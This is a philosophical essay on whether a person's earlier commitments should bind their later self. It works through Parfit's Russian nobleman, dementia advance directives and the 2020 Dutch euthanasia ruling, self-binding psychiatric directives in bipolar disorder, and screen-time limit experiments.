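Unlike the drinker at the party, who has her old view back by morning, someone whose ideals change in middle age may never return to the old ones. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in several years' time. He intends to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a legal document that will give it away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he changes his mind and begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and regard her husband "only as his corrupted later self". Suppose she promises, and in middle age, with his ideals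 gone, he asks her to consent to revoking the document.

### Two settled standpoints

Parfit compares the nobleman with a man who asks you never to give him cigarettes, however much he begs. You can refuse the smoker later because addiction impairs his judgement, as extreme pain might, or as the Sirens' song impaired Odysseus's. The nobleman's judgement is not impaired in this way, and he has not lost any mental capacity, as a patient with dementia may have.

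The nobleman therefore passes Frankfurt's and Bratman's tests at both ages. At twenty-five he is wholehearted about giving up the land. He has a policy of giving great weight to the peasants' claim to it, and none of his other policies conflicts with this one. At fifty he is just as wholehearted about leaving the estate to his children, and a different policy guides his decisions just as steadily. He is never torn between the two policies, as Sartre's student was between his, because he never holds both at once.

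Bratman's solution to temptation does not help the young nobleman either. It relies on the drinker being glad the next day that she kept her resolution. If the nobleman's wife refuses him, he will probably regret the arrangement for the rest of his life.

Counting his time-slices gives an odd verdict, because the result depends on when he dies. If he is a socialist from twenty to forty and dies at seventy, the landowner outvotes the socialist by thirty years to twenty. If he dies at fifty-five, the socialist wins by twenty years to fifteen. His wife would have to guess how long he will live before she could answer him.

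### Acting on the ideals one has now

Perhaps people should act on the ideals they hold when they choose. Parfit argues for this with Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values sex, spontaneity, risk and strong emotions but expects to value security, status, wealth and tranquillity in twenty years. If he had to give equal weight to all his present and future desires, he might have to avoid signing petitions that could embarrass his more conservative middle-aged self. Parfit thinks this would be irrational, because the young man would be giving what he now finds worthless the same weight as what he now finds justified. Values resemble beliefs in this respect. I can say that something is true although I once didn't believe it, but I can't honestly say that it is true although I don't believe it now.

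Parfit answers the objection that people grow wiser by saying that if I can predict a particular change in my views, and think the later view will be better justified, I have in effect already changed my mind. He also considers a sceptic who finds it arrogant for me to assume that I am more likely to be right now than later. But this doubt applies equally to the assumption that I am more likely to be right than other people. If the doubt is justified, I should give equal weight to the values of everyone who is as likely to be right as I am, not just to my own values at other times.

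This seems a good account of how the nobleman should think, but it supports him both when he signs the document and when he tries to revoke it. If his wife defers to his present ideals, which are now those of a landowner, she should consent to revoking it. Parfit believes she may have a reason to refuse, but he bases it on her promise, not on what her husband has reason to do.

### Equal concern for a whole life

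Philosophers sometimes call being true to one's present ideals "authenticity", and contrast it with prudence, concern for one's life as a whole. In *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, Brink (2010) defends prudence. He argues that the timing of a benefit or harm within a person's life does not matter in itself. It can be rational to give something up now for a greater good later, because the person who makes the sacrifice also gains from it.

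Brink denies that the nobleman is a counterexample. Prudence requires equal concern only within a single life, so if losing his ideals replaced the nobleman with someone else, prudence would not require the young man to consider the landowner at all. But Brink thinks he remains the same person. Parfit's theory of identity uses both psychological connectedness, which consists of direct links such as remembering an experience or acting on an earlier intention, and continuity, which consists of overlapping chains of such links. Brink argues that identity has to depend on continuity, because if the man of fifty is the man of thirty-five, and the man of thirty-five is the man of twenty, then the man of fifty is the man of twenty, even if few direct links remain. Brink adds that if weaker links gave people less reason to care about their later selves, a neo-Nazi would have less prudential reason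 to become tolerant the more thoroughly becoming tolerant would change him.

He also doubts that many conflicts of this kind are unavoidable. Young socialists can usually avoid becoming complacent landowners, and the nobleman could, for instance, live in the village and keep his radical friends. When a conflict is unavoidable, Brink considers how worthwhile the ideals are. If the later ideals are better, a person has reason to serve them even before she holds them, though she may not be able to know this. If both are worthless, she should look for a third. If they are about equally valuable, she should try to leave room for both, as a young athlete might by keeping up some of her education. If she can't make room for both, she might accept modest success in each or toss a coin.

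While he is a socialist, the nobleman will not regard giving away half the land as a fair compromise between his two sets of ideals, because he then thinks that none of it is rightly his. His socialism also isn't mainly a view about what would make his own life go well. Equal concern for all parts of his life cannot settle what he owes the peasants, who are not part of it. His wife could follow Brink's advice only by judging which ideals are better, and her husband at twenty-five and at fifty would disagree about that.

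### The promise

If the nobleman's wife gives priority to his earlier commitment because he made it first, she relies on a rule that would undermine the young man's own position. If he had solemnly resolved at fifteen to keep the estate together, his socialist plan would never have had any authority. Parfit has an example that shows why people can't make a commitment irrevocable by declaring it permanent. A general orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If he then orders them to retreat, they should retreat.

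Most people think that someone who receives a promise can always release the other person from it, provided he is in his right mind. Parfit says that the nobleman's wife can accept this and still think her husband has not released her, but only if she thinks he is, in some sense, not the man she promised. She may feel that the young man she loved and married no longer exists. Her promise would then be like a promise to look after someone's children, made to him before he died. Parfit says only that she might plausibly see it this way. He admits that there are no fixed criteria for when a new self begins. The wife may be sincere, but he also admits that people could use such talk dishonestly, as a man would if he blamed his past self for a bank robbery he committed this morning.

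Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, finds this case much less simple than it looks. Parfit suggests that people cannot bind their later selves by a promise, yet if the landowner is a different self, the young socialist has signed away another self's inheritance. The wife has also changed over some twenty years, and if she is now a new self, she never made the promise. If both are only partly new, she keeps some of her obligation, but her husband keeps some of his power to release her from it, especially as she made the promise to her husband and not only to the socialist in him. Beck also points out that if the young man is as good as dead, she is his widow, and because the document requires the consent of his wife, she would no longer have any say.

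These objections are convincing against dividing the marriage among successive selves, but the wife could still have reasons to refuse that don't require her to think her husband has been replaced. Suppose the couple told the peasants about the plan, and some of them borrowed money to buy ploughs. The peasants would then have a complaint if the couple withdrew the plan, and the nobleman could not waive that complaint for them. But this reason would be just as strong if he had kept his ideals and simply needed the money. It comes from what the couple owe to other people, and it does not settle which of his decisions best represents him. Taken alone, her promise to him seems to lapse when he releases her from it.

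### Learning and drift

The wife may hesitate because of how her husband changed. On one view, a commitment lapses only when the person has properly reconsidered it. A person may revise a commitment by reopening the question and reaching a new answer, or drift from it by gradually ceasing to live by it without reopening the question. It is hard to say what counts as proper reconsideration without deciding in advance which ideals are right.

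Parfit offers one possible standard when he distinguishes changing one's mind from merely losing a desire. Between the ages of seven and twenty-four, he wanted most of all to be a poet. He later lost the desire, but he never came to think poetry less worthwhile. The nobleman may similarly have stopped caring about the peasants' claim without ever concluding that it was mistaken. This matters more in his case. Hardly anyone thinks Parfit has a strong reason to write poems he no longer wants to write, but a man who still believes he ought to give his land away can't excuse himself by saying he has lost interest.

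Korsgaard's distinction between changing oneself and being changed suggests another standard, under which the method of change need not matter. She says that a coward who wanted courage for good reasons might choose surgery or medication over years of practice, and the change would still be his own. By contrast, she quotes John Stuart Mill's complaint about people who never ask what they prefer, because it does not occur to them to want anything except what is customary. His complaint fairly describes how many young radicals become respectable. Korsgaard leaves open what to say about someone who changes drastically after a tragedy. She also allows that a person can make a desire his own by endorsing it on reflection, even if it simply arose in him.

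Requiring an argument for every change would be too strict. Pettigrew describes Brenda, an atheist who sees Michelangelo's *Pietà* on a weekend trip to the Vatican. It moves her so deeply that she goes back each day to see it, and she finds God. On the way home she is fatally injured in a car accident and asks for a priest. Pettigrew contrasts her with Bill, a lifelong atheist who is tempted to call a priest only because he is terrified of death. Pettigrew thinks Brenda has really changed, while Bill still holds his old values and fear is interfering with them. Brenda could not have proved anything to her former self, but she had paid close attention to what was changing her.

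A third standard is whether the person can still respond to his old reasons. Pettigrew observes that people who believe in objective values tend to ignore their past opinions, because they assume their present ones already include any wisdom in them. That assumption is reasonable if someone has thought his old reasons through, but not if he has merely forgotten them. The nobleman might have changed in either of these ways, among others.

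| What happened | Does he have a new view of what is right? | Was the change his own doing? | Can he answer his old reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He visited estates whose owners had given them away, saw the peasants lose the land to moneylenders, and concluded that a gift would fail | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| He lost touch with his radical friends, dined with landowners and picked up their opinions | Yes | Hardly | No |
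| He still thinks the peasants should have the land, but he now wants the money more | No | Unclear | No |
| He picked up the landowners' opinions, then studied the question and found that he agreed with them | Yes | In the end | Perhaps |

The first man has learned something, the second has drifted, and the third has not revised his ideals at all. The last is the hardest to judge, because he has reconsidered his ideals, but only after spending time among landowners had shaped his thinking. Still, everyone's thinking is shaped by something, so it would be harsh to disqualify him for that.

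To check whether these standards favour socialism, we can reverse the case. Suppose a young conservative makes his wife promise never to let him break up the estate, and in middle age he becomes a socialist and wants to give it away. The same three questions apply to him. Readers who sympathise with the peasants may be more willing to release him from his earlier commitment, which suggests that some of the appeal of Parfit's example comes from its politics. We should also ask how the first commitment came about. If the young Russian picked up socialism from his friends in a single term at university, he drifted into it. A standard that applied only to giving up ideals would favour whichever ones he happened to adopt first.

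So the standards can be neutral between the socialist and the landowner and still favour people who think they ought to question their commitments over people who think that questioning a commitment already betrays it. Parfit's young nobleman seems close to the second group. He asked his wife to refuse him if he *ever* changed his mind, so he would have considered the man who learned about the moneylenders no less corrupt than the man who enjoyed the dinners.

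If Parfit is right about growing wiser, the young man can't call a particular future opinion wiser than his own without already accepting it. But he could have made a better request by saying what kind of reconsideration he would respect. For instance, he might have asked his wife not to consent until he had spent a year living in the village.

### What a past self is owed

Pettigrew offers a reason to give weight to past ideals that does not depend on how the person lost them. In his example, Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, and she gave up time with her friends to practise and to study. Two weeks ago her values changed, and she now wants above all to study particle physics. On a single day, friends invite her to join their band and a university offers her a place to read physics. Pettigrew thinks she should give some weight to what she used to want, because she would not have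 the university place without her earlier self's work. Many philosophers would instead tell her to ignore her past preferences.

Pettigrew argues from a case with two people. Roshni's grandmother gave up her painting and country walks to teach Roshni, and privately hoped she would go to university. The grandmother has died, and Roshni is deciding whether to go. Pettigrew thinks Roshni ought to give this hope some weight. His beneficiary principle extends the point to a single life. If a person's present self has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by past selves, it must give some weight to what those selves wanted, and more weight if the sacrifices were greater. The principle is attractive in the nobleman's case because his wife would not need to decide whether he was wiser at twenty-five or at fifty.

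Pettigrew does not apply it to the nobleman, and it would give the young socialist very little claim on his later self, because the estate comes from his family and he has given up nothing to get it. We might change the story so that he lived on bread and soup for ten years to pay off the mortgage. But Pettigrew adds a condition to exclude people who do favours in order to put others in their debt: an act is not a sacrifice if achieving its purpose would make up for what the person gave up. If Roshni's grandmother taught her in order to get her to university, that was an investment, and it was a sacrifice only if she wanted Roshni to be able to choose. By the same reasoning, the young man has no claim on his later self if he paid off the mortgage so that the peasants would get the land free of debt, but he does if he did it to leave his later self free. So a past self with a definite plan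 for the benefit may have less of a claim than one with no plan, which is nearly the opposite of what the planning theory would suggest.

The principle also requires the benefit to be just. The young man thinks the land rightly belongs to the peasants. If he is correct, the principle does not apply, and his wife would have to take sides after all.

Pettigrew uses the nobleman's case to support his view that selves with values closer to the chooser's should count for more in the weighted sum. One advantage of this weighting is that a distant self can't outweigh the others just by wanting something more intensely, because more extreme values are also further from the chooser's and so count for less. But closeness favours whichever self is choosing, as Burri's example of Fernanda showed, so the wife can't use it to decide which of her husband's two decisions to follow.

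### When one project gives way to another

The planning theory does not require the nobleman to remain a socialist, because Bratman allows people to reject an old plan decisively. He may keep part of the old plan, still intending to do right by the people who work his land but now thinking that low rents and a school would serve them better than a gift. Or he may have replaced his old project with a new one. His plans at fifty are then less connected with his plans at twenty-five, but they are no less his.

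So his wife can find out whether he has made a new decision, instead of trying to work out which of the two men is the real one. She is unusually well placed to do this because she heard his original reasons and may remember them better than he does. She can repeat them and ask how he would answer them now. She can also ask him to spend a summer on the estate before she gives her answer, which would be little hardship for him if he has really made up his mind.

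If he does all this and still wants to keep the land, she can't refuse him for the sake of his self-governance. She may still refuse because the peasants have relied on the plan, or because she remains a socialist herself and the document gives her a veto. But she should tell him that those are her own reasons, instead of claiming to act for the man he used to be. If all he can say is that everyone grows out of such ideas, she has some reason to doubt that he has reconsidered anything yet, and it seems reasonable for her to wait.

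## Advance directives and self-binding directives in medicine

Parfit's nobleman could reason as well at fifty as at twenty-five, so his wife could put his old arguments to him and listen to his answers. Doctors often can't do this with their patients. A patient with advanced dementia, or in the middle of a manic episode, may not understand a decision well enough to make it, which doctors call lacking decision-making capacity. Many countries let people prepare for this by writing an advance directive, which states the treatments they want or refuse if they later lose capacity. If the patient then seems to want something different, the hospital has to choose between the earlier plan and the present wish.

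### Margo

In 1991 Andrew Firlik, then a medical student, described a woman with Alzheimer's disease in a short article called *Margo's Logo*. Margo was in her mid-fifties, and he visited her regularly. She told him she liked mystery novels, but he noticed that her place in the book jumped around from day to day. In her art class she painted nearly the same picture every time. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known.

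Ronald Dworkin made the case famous in *Life's Dominion* (1993), where he added a hypothetical advance directive. Suppose that years earlier, while she was still competent, Margo had signed a document asking not to be treated for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's, and that she now catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. Dworkin thinks that giving her the antibiotics would violate her autonomy.

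He reaches this conclusion by asking why we should respect people's decisions about their own lives. One answer is that people usually know best what is good for them. If that were the only reason, Margo's document would have little authority, because at forty-five she could not have known how much she would enjoy her days at fifty-five. Dworkin prefers the answer that respecting people's decisions lets them shape their lives according to their own convictions. Margo can no longer do this, but she once could, and she did it partly by signing the document. Her decision therefore stays in force until someone capable of making a new one replaces it. Dworkin compares her to a Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood transfusions in writing and then, while delirious, begs for one. If we expected him to recover and be appalled at what we had done, Dworkin says, giving him the blood would violate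 his autonomy.

He also thinks that Margo's document serves her interests. People have experiential interests in enjoying themselves and avoiding pain, and critical interests in their lives going well by standards they believe in. Margo's experiential interests favour the antibiotics. But if she was convinced that years of dementia would spoil her life as a whole, her critical interests favour leaving the pneumonia untreated, even though she no longer remembers believing this.

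Bratman's planning theory supports Dworkin's argument less than their similarity suggests. Margo is not carrying out her plan, and she no longer has the standpoint it came from, so she is not governing herself by it. If her doctors withhold the antibiotics, they are carrying out the plan for her. They may be right to do so, but their reason has to be what they owe to the woman who signed the directive, not anything Margo is doing now.

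Rebecca Dresser replied on behalf of the present patient in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubts that most people have the kind of view about their lives as a whole that Dworkin describes, since many take each day as it comes. She also points out that people sign advance directives knowing very little about dementia. A doctor would not accept consent to surgery from someone so badly informed. A patient who still had capacity could change her mind as she learned more, but Margo can't. If doctors follow her directive, she will die of pneumonia for the sake of values she no longer cares about.

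If Margo had spent a year volunteering in a nursing home before she signed, that would answer the objection about ignorance but not the one about who bears the loss, which is where Dworkin and Dresser really disagree. Giving each year of her life a vote would not settle it either. If she held her conviction for twenty-five adult years and lives with dementia for ten, a count of all those years favors the conviction, but a count of only the years still to come gives it no votes. Dworkin himself allows that we might find it unforgivable to let someone die when she plainly enjoys her life, though he thinks our reason would then be something other than her right to decide.

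In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska argues that both of them overlook what many patients can still do. People with dementia often lose their grasp of their lives as a whole well before they stop valuing things. On her account, someone who values an activity, rather than just wanting it, thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and her self-respect depends partly on how well she does at it. One of her examples is Dr B, an Alzheimer's patient who took part in a psychologist's research. He regarded the research as serious scientific work and dismissed the games at his day centre as filler. He could not have organised the project, but other people could do that for him. Jaworska thinks that a patient who can still value things in this way can exercise autonomy with help, and that carers should follow what he values now, even against an earlier directive.

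Jaworska's account of valuing is closer to Watson's account of values than to Bratman's plans, because Dr B needs only a view about what is worth doing, not a policy. Carers can also look for signs of valuing, such as pride in a task or shame at failing at it. But the account does not settle Margo's case, because Firlik describes her as contented, and a person can be contented without valuing anything in Jaworska's sense. If Margo no longer valued anything in that sense, the argument between Dworkin and Dresser is still open.

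### The Dutch ruling of 2020

The Dutch euthanasia law of 2002 lets a doctor end a patient's life if the doctor meets certain requirements of due care. People can make the request in writing, in case they can't express their will later. The Netherlands has therefore had to decide when a doctor may act on such a request, which is a harder question than whether to withhold antibiotics.

In April 2016 a doctor in a nursing home ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia (summarised in Pans 2022). The woman had recently moved into the home. She was confused, angry and frightened, cried a lot and wandered at night. Her wish to die came and went, and she could no longer express it well. The doctor did not discuss it with her, and put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. The woman sat up at the injection, either to resist or because it startled her.

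She had made written requests in 2012 and 2015, which Pans describes as unclear. The 2012 request was for euthanasia once she could no longer live at home with her husband, while she was still to some extent competent. The 2015 request was for euthanasia when she herself thought the time had come. By 2016 she could no longer live at home, but she was also no longer competent. Taken literally, neither request covers a woman who can't say whether the time has come. Someone who knew her might still think that she had most dreaded living in a nursing home with dementia, and that this had now happened.

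A district court found that the doctor had acted with due care. The Procurator General appealed to clarify the law, and the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) rejected the appeal. It held that a doctor may act on a written request for euthanasia after advanced dementia has left the patient unable to form or express a will. The request must specifically ask for euthanasia in that situation, but the doctor may look beyond its wording to other circumstances that show what the patient intended. The doctor does not have to confirm with a patient in this state that she still wants to die. If she might behave unpredictably, the doctor may sedate her beforehand.

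The Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie review every euthanasia case. In the *Inlegvel EuthanasieCode 2018*, an insert to their code of practice, they concluded that a written statement can replace the spoken request.

The ruling partly supports Dworkin's view, but the court set limits that he would not. The patient must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. The court says that this suffering usually comes from another physical illness, though advanced dementia alone may be enough. Doctors have reason to consult two independent colleagues instead of one. The ruling permits doctors to act on the directive but does not require them to.

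Margo would therefore not qualify for euthanasia under Dutch law, however clearly she had asked for it, because she was happy. But if she had instead refused antibiotics in advance, her refusal would normally bind her doctors. Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025) explain in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* that Dutch euthanasia law grew out of court cases about doctors torn between preserving life and relieving suffering. Under that law, the patient's request matters, but so does the doctor's duty to relieve suffering, so a request is not enough when the patient, like Margo, is not suffering.

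In *Kardinaal Eijk reageert op uitspraak Hoge Raad over euthanasie bij demente vrouw*, a reaction on behalf of the Dutch bishops, Eijk asks whether a declaration signed four years earlier still expresses what the patient wants. The court's ruling partly addresses this question, since the doctor may not go ahead if the patient's words or behaviour show that her condition is not the one she had in mind. A doctor therefore could not euthanise a woman who had asked to die because she expected to be miserable in a nursing home but turned out to like it there.

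But the sedative can remove some of this evidence, because someone who is drowsy before the injection can't easily show that she objects to it. Even without a sedative, sitting up might mean resistance or just surprise. The court's two rules are compatible only if the doctor looks for signs of objection over the days or weeks before giving the sedative, and takes them seriously when they appear. A patient whose wish to die comes and goes will show signs both for and against it. The court remarked that the outcome in such cases will never be self-evident.

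### Asking for treatment one will refuse

People with dementia do not get better, but someone with bipolar disorder may be manic in spring and well by summer, and may have been through this several times. Suppose Nadia has had three manic episodes. Each began with several nights of almost no sleep. Each time, she refused help for weeks, and the episode ended in debt and a compulsory stay in hospital. Now that she is well, she wants doctors to step in sooner next time, even though she expects to tell them then that she has never felt better.

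She can put this in a self-binding directive, in which a person asks others to override his or her refusals in a foreseen later state. People also call them Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens, and told them to ignore his pleas for release. The Netherlands has recognised such directives in law since 2008, and a new act on compulsory mental health care replaced the original rules in 2020.

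Under Dutch law, Nadia draws up her directive with the clinician responsible for her care. GGZ Oost Brabant, a mental health provider, tells patients that they must be at least sixteen and that an independent expert must confirm they understand the directive and its possible consequences. Nadia must then describe when the directive takes effect, for example if she sleeps less than four hours a night for three nights and stops taking her medication. She must also state what care she wants, how long it may last against her will, how long the document remains valid, and whom the staff should contact.

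When those circumstances arise, a second, independent psychiatrist has to review the case and a judge has to authorise the treatment before Nadia's clinicians can act on the directive. Compulsory care normally requires a risk of serious harm to the patient or to others, but the directive allows doctors to intervene earlier. The treatment can't last longer than the time Nadia allowed. To change or revoke the directive, she has to meet the same conditions as when she made it, including the assessment of her capacity. Otherwise she could cancel it in the first days of an episode, when she wanted it to work.

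Few people in the Netherlands have a self-binding directive. Van Melle and Scholten (2023) interviewed seven patients who had made one, thirteen professionals who had worked with them and one policy expert. They found many complaints about how the directives work in practice, including that a directive may be unavailable in a crisis. In one case the outpatient team told the ward about a patient's directive only after a week, though she had asked for medication as soon as she was admitted. Ruhr University Bochum (2023), summarising related research in three countries, reports a recommendation to store directives digitally. *Integration of Psychiatric Advance Directives Into the Patient-Accessible Electronic Health Record* discusses the same idea.

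It can also be hard to tell when a directive should take effect. One patient's directive allowed for a little excitement, but the patient found it hard to say where excitement ended and mania began. Another patient's sister called the clinic to say that things were going wrong. The staff replied that they had seen the patient the day before and noticed nothing, but within a few weeks it was clear that the sister had been right.

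### What patients think

The largest study of patients' views comes from Britain. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed an online survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent in 2017 to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. 1,131 people, including carers, completed it (5.61 per cent). After exclusions, 932 respondents remained who said that a professional had diagnosed them with bipolar disorder.

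The researchers asked whether it was a good idea for people to make a statement asking others to follow their advance care plan even if they reject it once they are ill. Of the 932 respondents, 719 (77 per cent) said it definitely or probably was, 120 were neutral and 90 were against. The researchers then studied the reasons that 565 of them gave in their own words. In this group, 82 per cent were in favour, 7 per cent ambivalent and 12 per cent against. The 77 per cent is the better figure for the whole sample, because undecided people were much less likely to explain their answers.

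Of the 463 supporters who gave reasons, 411 (89 per cent) said that illness distorts their thinking. Most did not argue mainly from the harm that treatment would prevent. They usually described a definite change from one state to another, not a gradual decline, and many wrote as if the person who refuses treatment were not really them. "It gives back the power to me," said one respondent, who had already given staff permission to detain them.

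Those who objected often disagreed on this point. Twenty-six of the 65 said their thinking when unwell could still be valid. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human." Another enjoyed being manic, got a lot done, and thought that only depression made them destructive. This respondent expected a psychiatrist to press for a directive that covered mania too. The objection seems to reflect a settled view, so a directive that sent this person to hospital for mania would not express what they had decided when well. Nadia's directive has authority because it states her decision, and a standard form that assumed every patient wants treatment would lack that authority.

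The survey has limits. Its respondents were mostly white, female and well educated, and people already interested in planning ahead were more likely to answer. The question also covers more than self-binding treatment, since someone who had planned to stay at home and refuse all drugs could have said yes to it. But many supporters knew what compulsion was like, as 36 per cent of those who gave reasons in favour had been detained at some point, compared with 25 per cent of those against. Hindley, Stephenson and colleagues (2019), in *Why have I not been told about this?*, found in the same survey that interest in self-binding was associated with experience of compulsory treatment and with trust in mental health services. They also found that 88 per cent of respondents wanted to plan their care in advance and that 64 per cent had not done so.

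The results are awkward for the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which supports advance planning but wants to abolish both compulsory treatment and tests of mental capacity. It worries that such tests let officials take away a disabled person's right to decide. Gergel and colleagues answer that making a self-binding directive is an exercise of that right. This is a good answer for people who want such a directive, but it doesn't justify compulsory treatment for those who don't.

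There is much less evidence on whether self-binding directives make episodes shorter or less harmful. In the Dutch interviews, one psychologist described a patient whose recovery took up to twice as long when medication started late, and the policy expert said that just having a directive had kept some people in voluntary treatment. But all the patients interviewed had chosen to make a directive, so they were likely to approve of it. The 2025 comparison by Gloeckler and colleagues covers law, not outcomes. So few people in the Netherlands make these directives that any Dutch study of outcomes would have few cases.

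### Ulysses at the mast

Patients in the Dutch interviews often said that the directive preserved their autonomy. Bratman's distinction between managing oneself and governing oneself helps to show how far this is true. Ulysses planned well and his plan worked, but while the Sirens sang, the ropes determined what he did instead of his own choices. Bratman says that Ulysses managed himself successfully over time but did not govern himself over time, because he was not governing himself during those hours.

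Nadia, likewise, is not governing herself while nurses hold her and give her an injection she is refusing, and her signature from last year does not change this. She has still kept control over how her life goes on the whole. That is worth having, and people reasonably give up self-governance for a few hours whenever they have a general anaesthetic. But the hospital is the one using force, and it should not describe that force as her own action. It needs a reason to disregard her refusal as well as a record of her earlier request.

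A severe episode usually involves a lapse in self-governance. On Tuesday Nadia may intend to buy a house, and on Wednesday to give away all her money, without keeping either plan long enough to compare them. She then has no coherent standpoint for the doctors to override. Treatment does not make her govern herself that week, but it may let her start again sooner. In a note to his paper, Bratman considers cases, raised by Agnes Callard and Jennifer Morton, in which a lapse in self-governance leads to changes that support self-governance later. He would date the later self-governance from after the lapse, though he allows that one might, by courtesy, date it from the lapse itself. A forced admission seems to fit the stricter description, because it falls between two periods in which Nadia governs herself and is not part of either.

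The problem arises in the first days, before the debts and the danger, when the directive is most useful but Nadia may still have a standpoint. Suppose she has slept badly for three nights and missed her tablets, and tells the doctor calmly that her father has just died and that she would rather see how she feels on Friday. She meets the directive's trigger conditions, but she may be governing herself perfectly well. If the hospital admits her anyway, it is enforcing her earlier decision against her present one, rather than rescuing her from a state in which she can't decide.

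Some philosophers and lawyers would let it do so. Gergel and colleagues mention one proposal under which a directive applies whether or not the patient has lost capacity, and others that rely on the person's long-term values or the level of risk. Planning theory doesn't support the first proposal, because it allows people to reconsider. The drinker at the party may reject her resolution without anyone taking the glass from her. Nadia can reconsider too if she can still weigh her reasons, even if her plan is called a contract. Most respondents in the British survey seem to have agreed, since they assumed that staff would use the directive only after their ability to decide had broken down. They were also confident that the breakdown would be obvious, but the Dutch patients and their relatives did not always find it so.

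### Whether the earlier self rules the later one

If the directive applies only when Nadia can't decide, it does not put one self who can decide above another. For the same reason, it matters little how much of the year she is ill. In a bad year she might be ill for thirty weeks and well for twenty-two. If each week counted as one vote, the weeks of illness would cancel the directive, and only in the years when she needed it most.

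The worry returns if Nadia changes her mind while she is well. Suppose in March she reads about the side effects of her medication and decides she would rather risk an episode than take it again. She means to revise the directive but hasn't got round to the assessment when she falls ill in May. The rule that stops her from revoking the directive in a manic moment now holds her to a decision she had given up. Several respondents in Britain feared this. The expiry date limits the damage, and so would asking patients once or twice a year whether they still mean what they wrote. If a friend could show the judge what Nadia said in March, it would seem perverse to ignore it because the paperwork was incomplete.

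German law is much more relaxed about revocation and has no formal requirements for withdrawing an advance directive. Gloeckler and colleagues think this makes sense, because German directives mainly refuse treatment. A patient who withdraws a refusal too easily gets care she could have had anyway, while one who withdraws a request for early treatment too easily may lose her savings or her life. So how hard a plan should be to revoke depends partly on what happens if the revocation is a mistake.

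The same comparison shows that the Dutch rules can't be based only on respect for earlier decisions. A Dutch patient can ask in advance for compulsory treatment, but if she refuses it in advance, a court can still impose it once she meets the ordinary legal criteria. In Germany her refusal holds even if she is in hospital against her will. In Switzerland, once she is committed, doctors must consider her refusal but need not follow it. If Nadia has the authority when well to consent to treatment for when she is ill, it is hard to see why she should lack the authority to refuse it. Dutch law treats the directive partly as a way to help doctors protect patients. That may be defensible, but a patient who signs one should know that a request for treatment carries more weight than a refusal.

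The judge and the second psychiatrist offer better protection against a clinician or relative who reads too much into a bad night, but they also take time. A nurse practitioner in the Dutch study recalled a patient for whom everyone, including the court, agreed that treatment had to start at once. Authorisation was due within three days but did not arrive in time, and an episode can develop faster than that. Berghmans and van der Zanden (2012) had warned in *Choosing to limit choice*, written under the older law, that too many detailed rules would threaten the patients they were meant to empower. Van Melle and Scholten favour a quicker procedure, in which someone the patient trusts would apply jointly with the psychiatrist, and a judge would hear the patient and decide within 24 hours. Keeping the hearing matters most in a case like the one where Nadia's father has died, because she can explain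 herself to someone who did not help to write the plan.

Unlike Margo, Nadia will also be able to say afterwards whether her doctors did the right thing. Her approval would not prove much by itself, since treatment might have made her agreeable, but it counts for more because she held the same view before treatment began. She may not approve, in which case she can revise the directive. One Dutch patient said they had learned more from each episode about what to put in theirs, including which drugs to ask for and which to avoid. If Nadia decides that three bad nights were too few, she can make it five, or add that bereavement doesn't count.

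## Screen-time limits and content feeds

A daily limit on a phone app resembles Nadia's directive, with much less at stake. The user sets it in advance, expecting to want more time on reaching it. Phones also record what people do minute by minute, so researchers can compare the limits people set with what they then do.

### Limits people set for themselves

The usual benchmark is an experiment that Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) ran in 2020 and reported in *Digital Addiction*, which the *American Economic Review* published in 2022. They recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and analysed data from 1,933 of them. All participants installed an Android app that recorded their screen time. The study concentrated on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day.

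The researchers gave a randomly chosen group a tool for setting a daily limit on each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day. When the time ran out, most of the group could "snooze" the limit and get more time after a delay of zero to twenty minutes, while the rest could not snooze. Setting a limit was optional, but 89 per cent at some point set limits that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78 per cent still had such limits more than three weeks after the last survey.

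If people had kept to their limits, they would have spent 53 fewer minutes a day on their phones than before. Their use of the six apps fell by only 22 minutes, or 16 per cent, compared with the control group, mainly because they snoozed the limits. The effect was still 19 minutes in the final week, but about 12 of the 22 minutes went to other apps on the same phone. The researchers also asked people to choose between three more weeks with the tool and various sums of money. On average they would give up $4.20 to keep it. A fifth would give up more than $10, and about two-fifths would give up nothing.

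A snooze is ambiguous as a vote against the limits. Someone who snoozes may be giving in to temptation or may have a good reason to stay on Facebook that evening, and the phone records both the same way. Later choices are more informative. People could loosen a limit for the next day or opt out of limits for good, and only about 4 per cent opted out, so most people who broke their limits seem to have still wanted them.

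Allcott and colleagues say that people have a self-control problem when they consume more today than they would have chosen in advance. Using a model, they estimate that such problems account for 31 per cent of the time participants spent on the six apps. This definition gives priority to the earlier preference. It would count an unplanned hour watching videos of a friend's wedding as a failure of self-control, even if the viewer was glad of it. The surveys give some independent support for the limits. Looking back over the previous three weeks, participants with the tool reported a gap between their actual and ideal use that was about five percentage points smaller than for those without it, and they were more likely to think their phones made their lives better. So the limits did fairly well on Bratman's test of how a person later sees having kept to a plan. Their effect on general well-being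 was too small to distinguish from chance.

A second treatment shows that a person's choices at each moment are not independent votes, because how much people want to use their phones depends partly on how much they used them before. For three weeks, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the six apps. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that.

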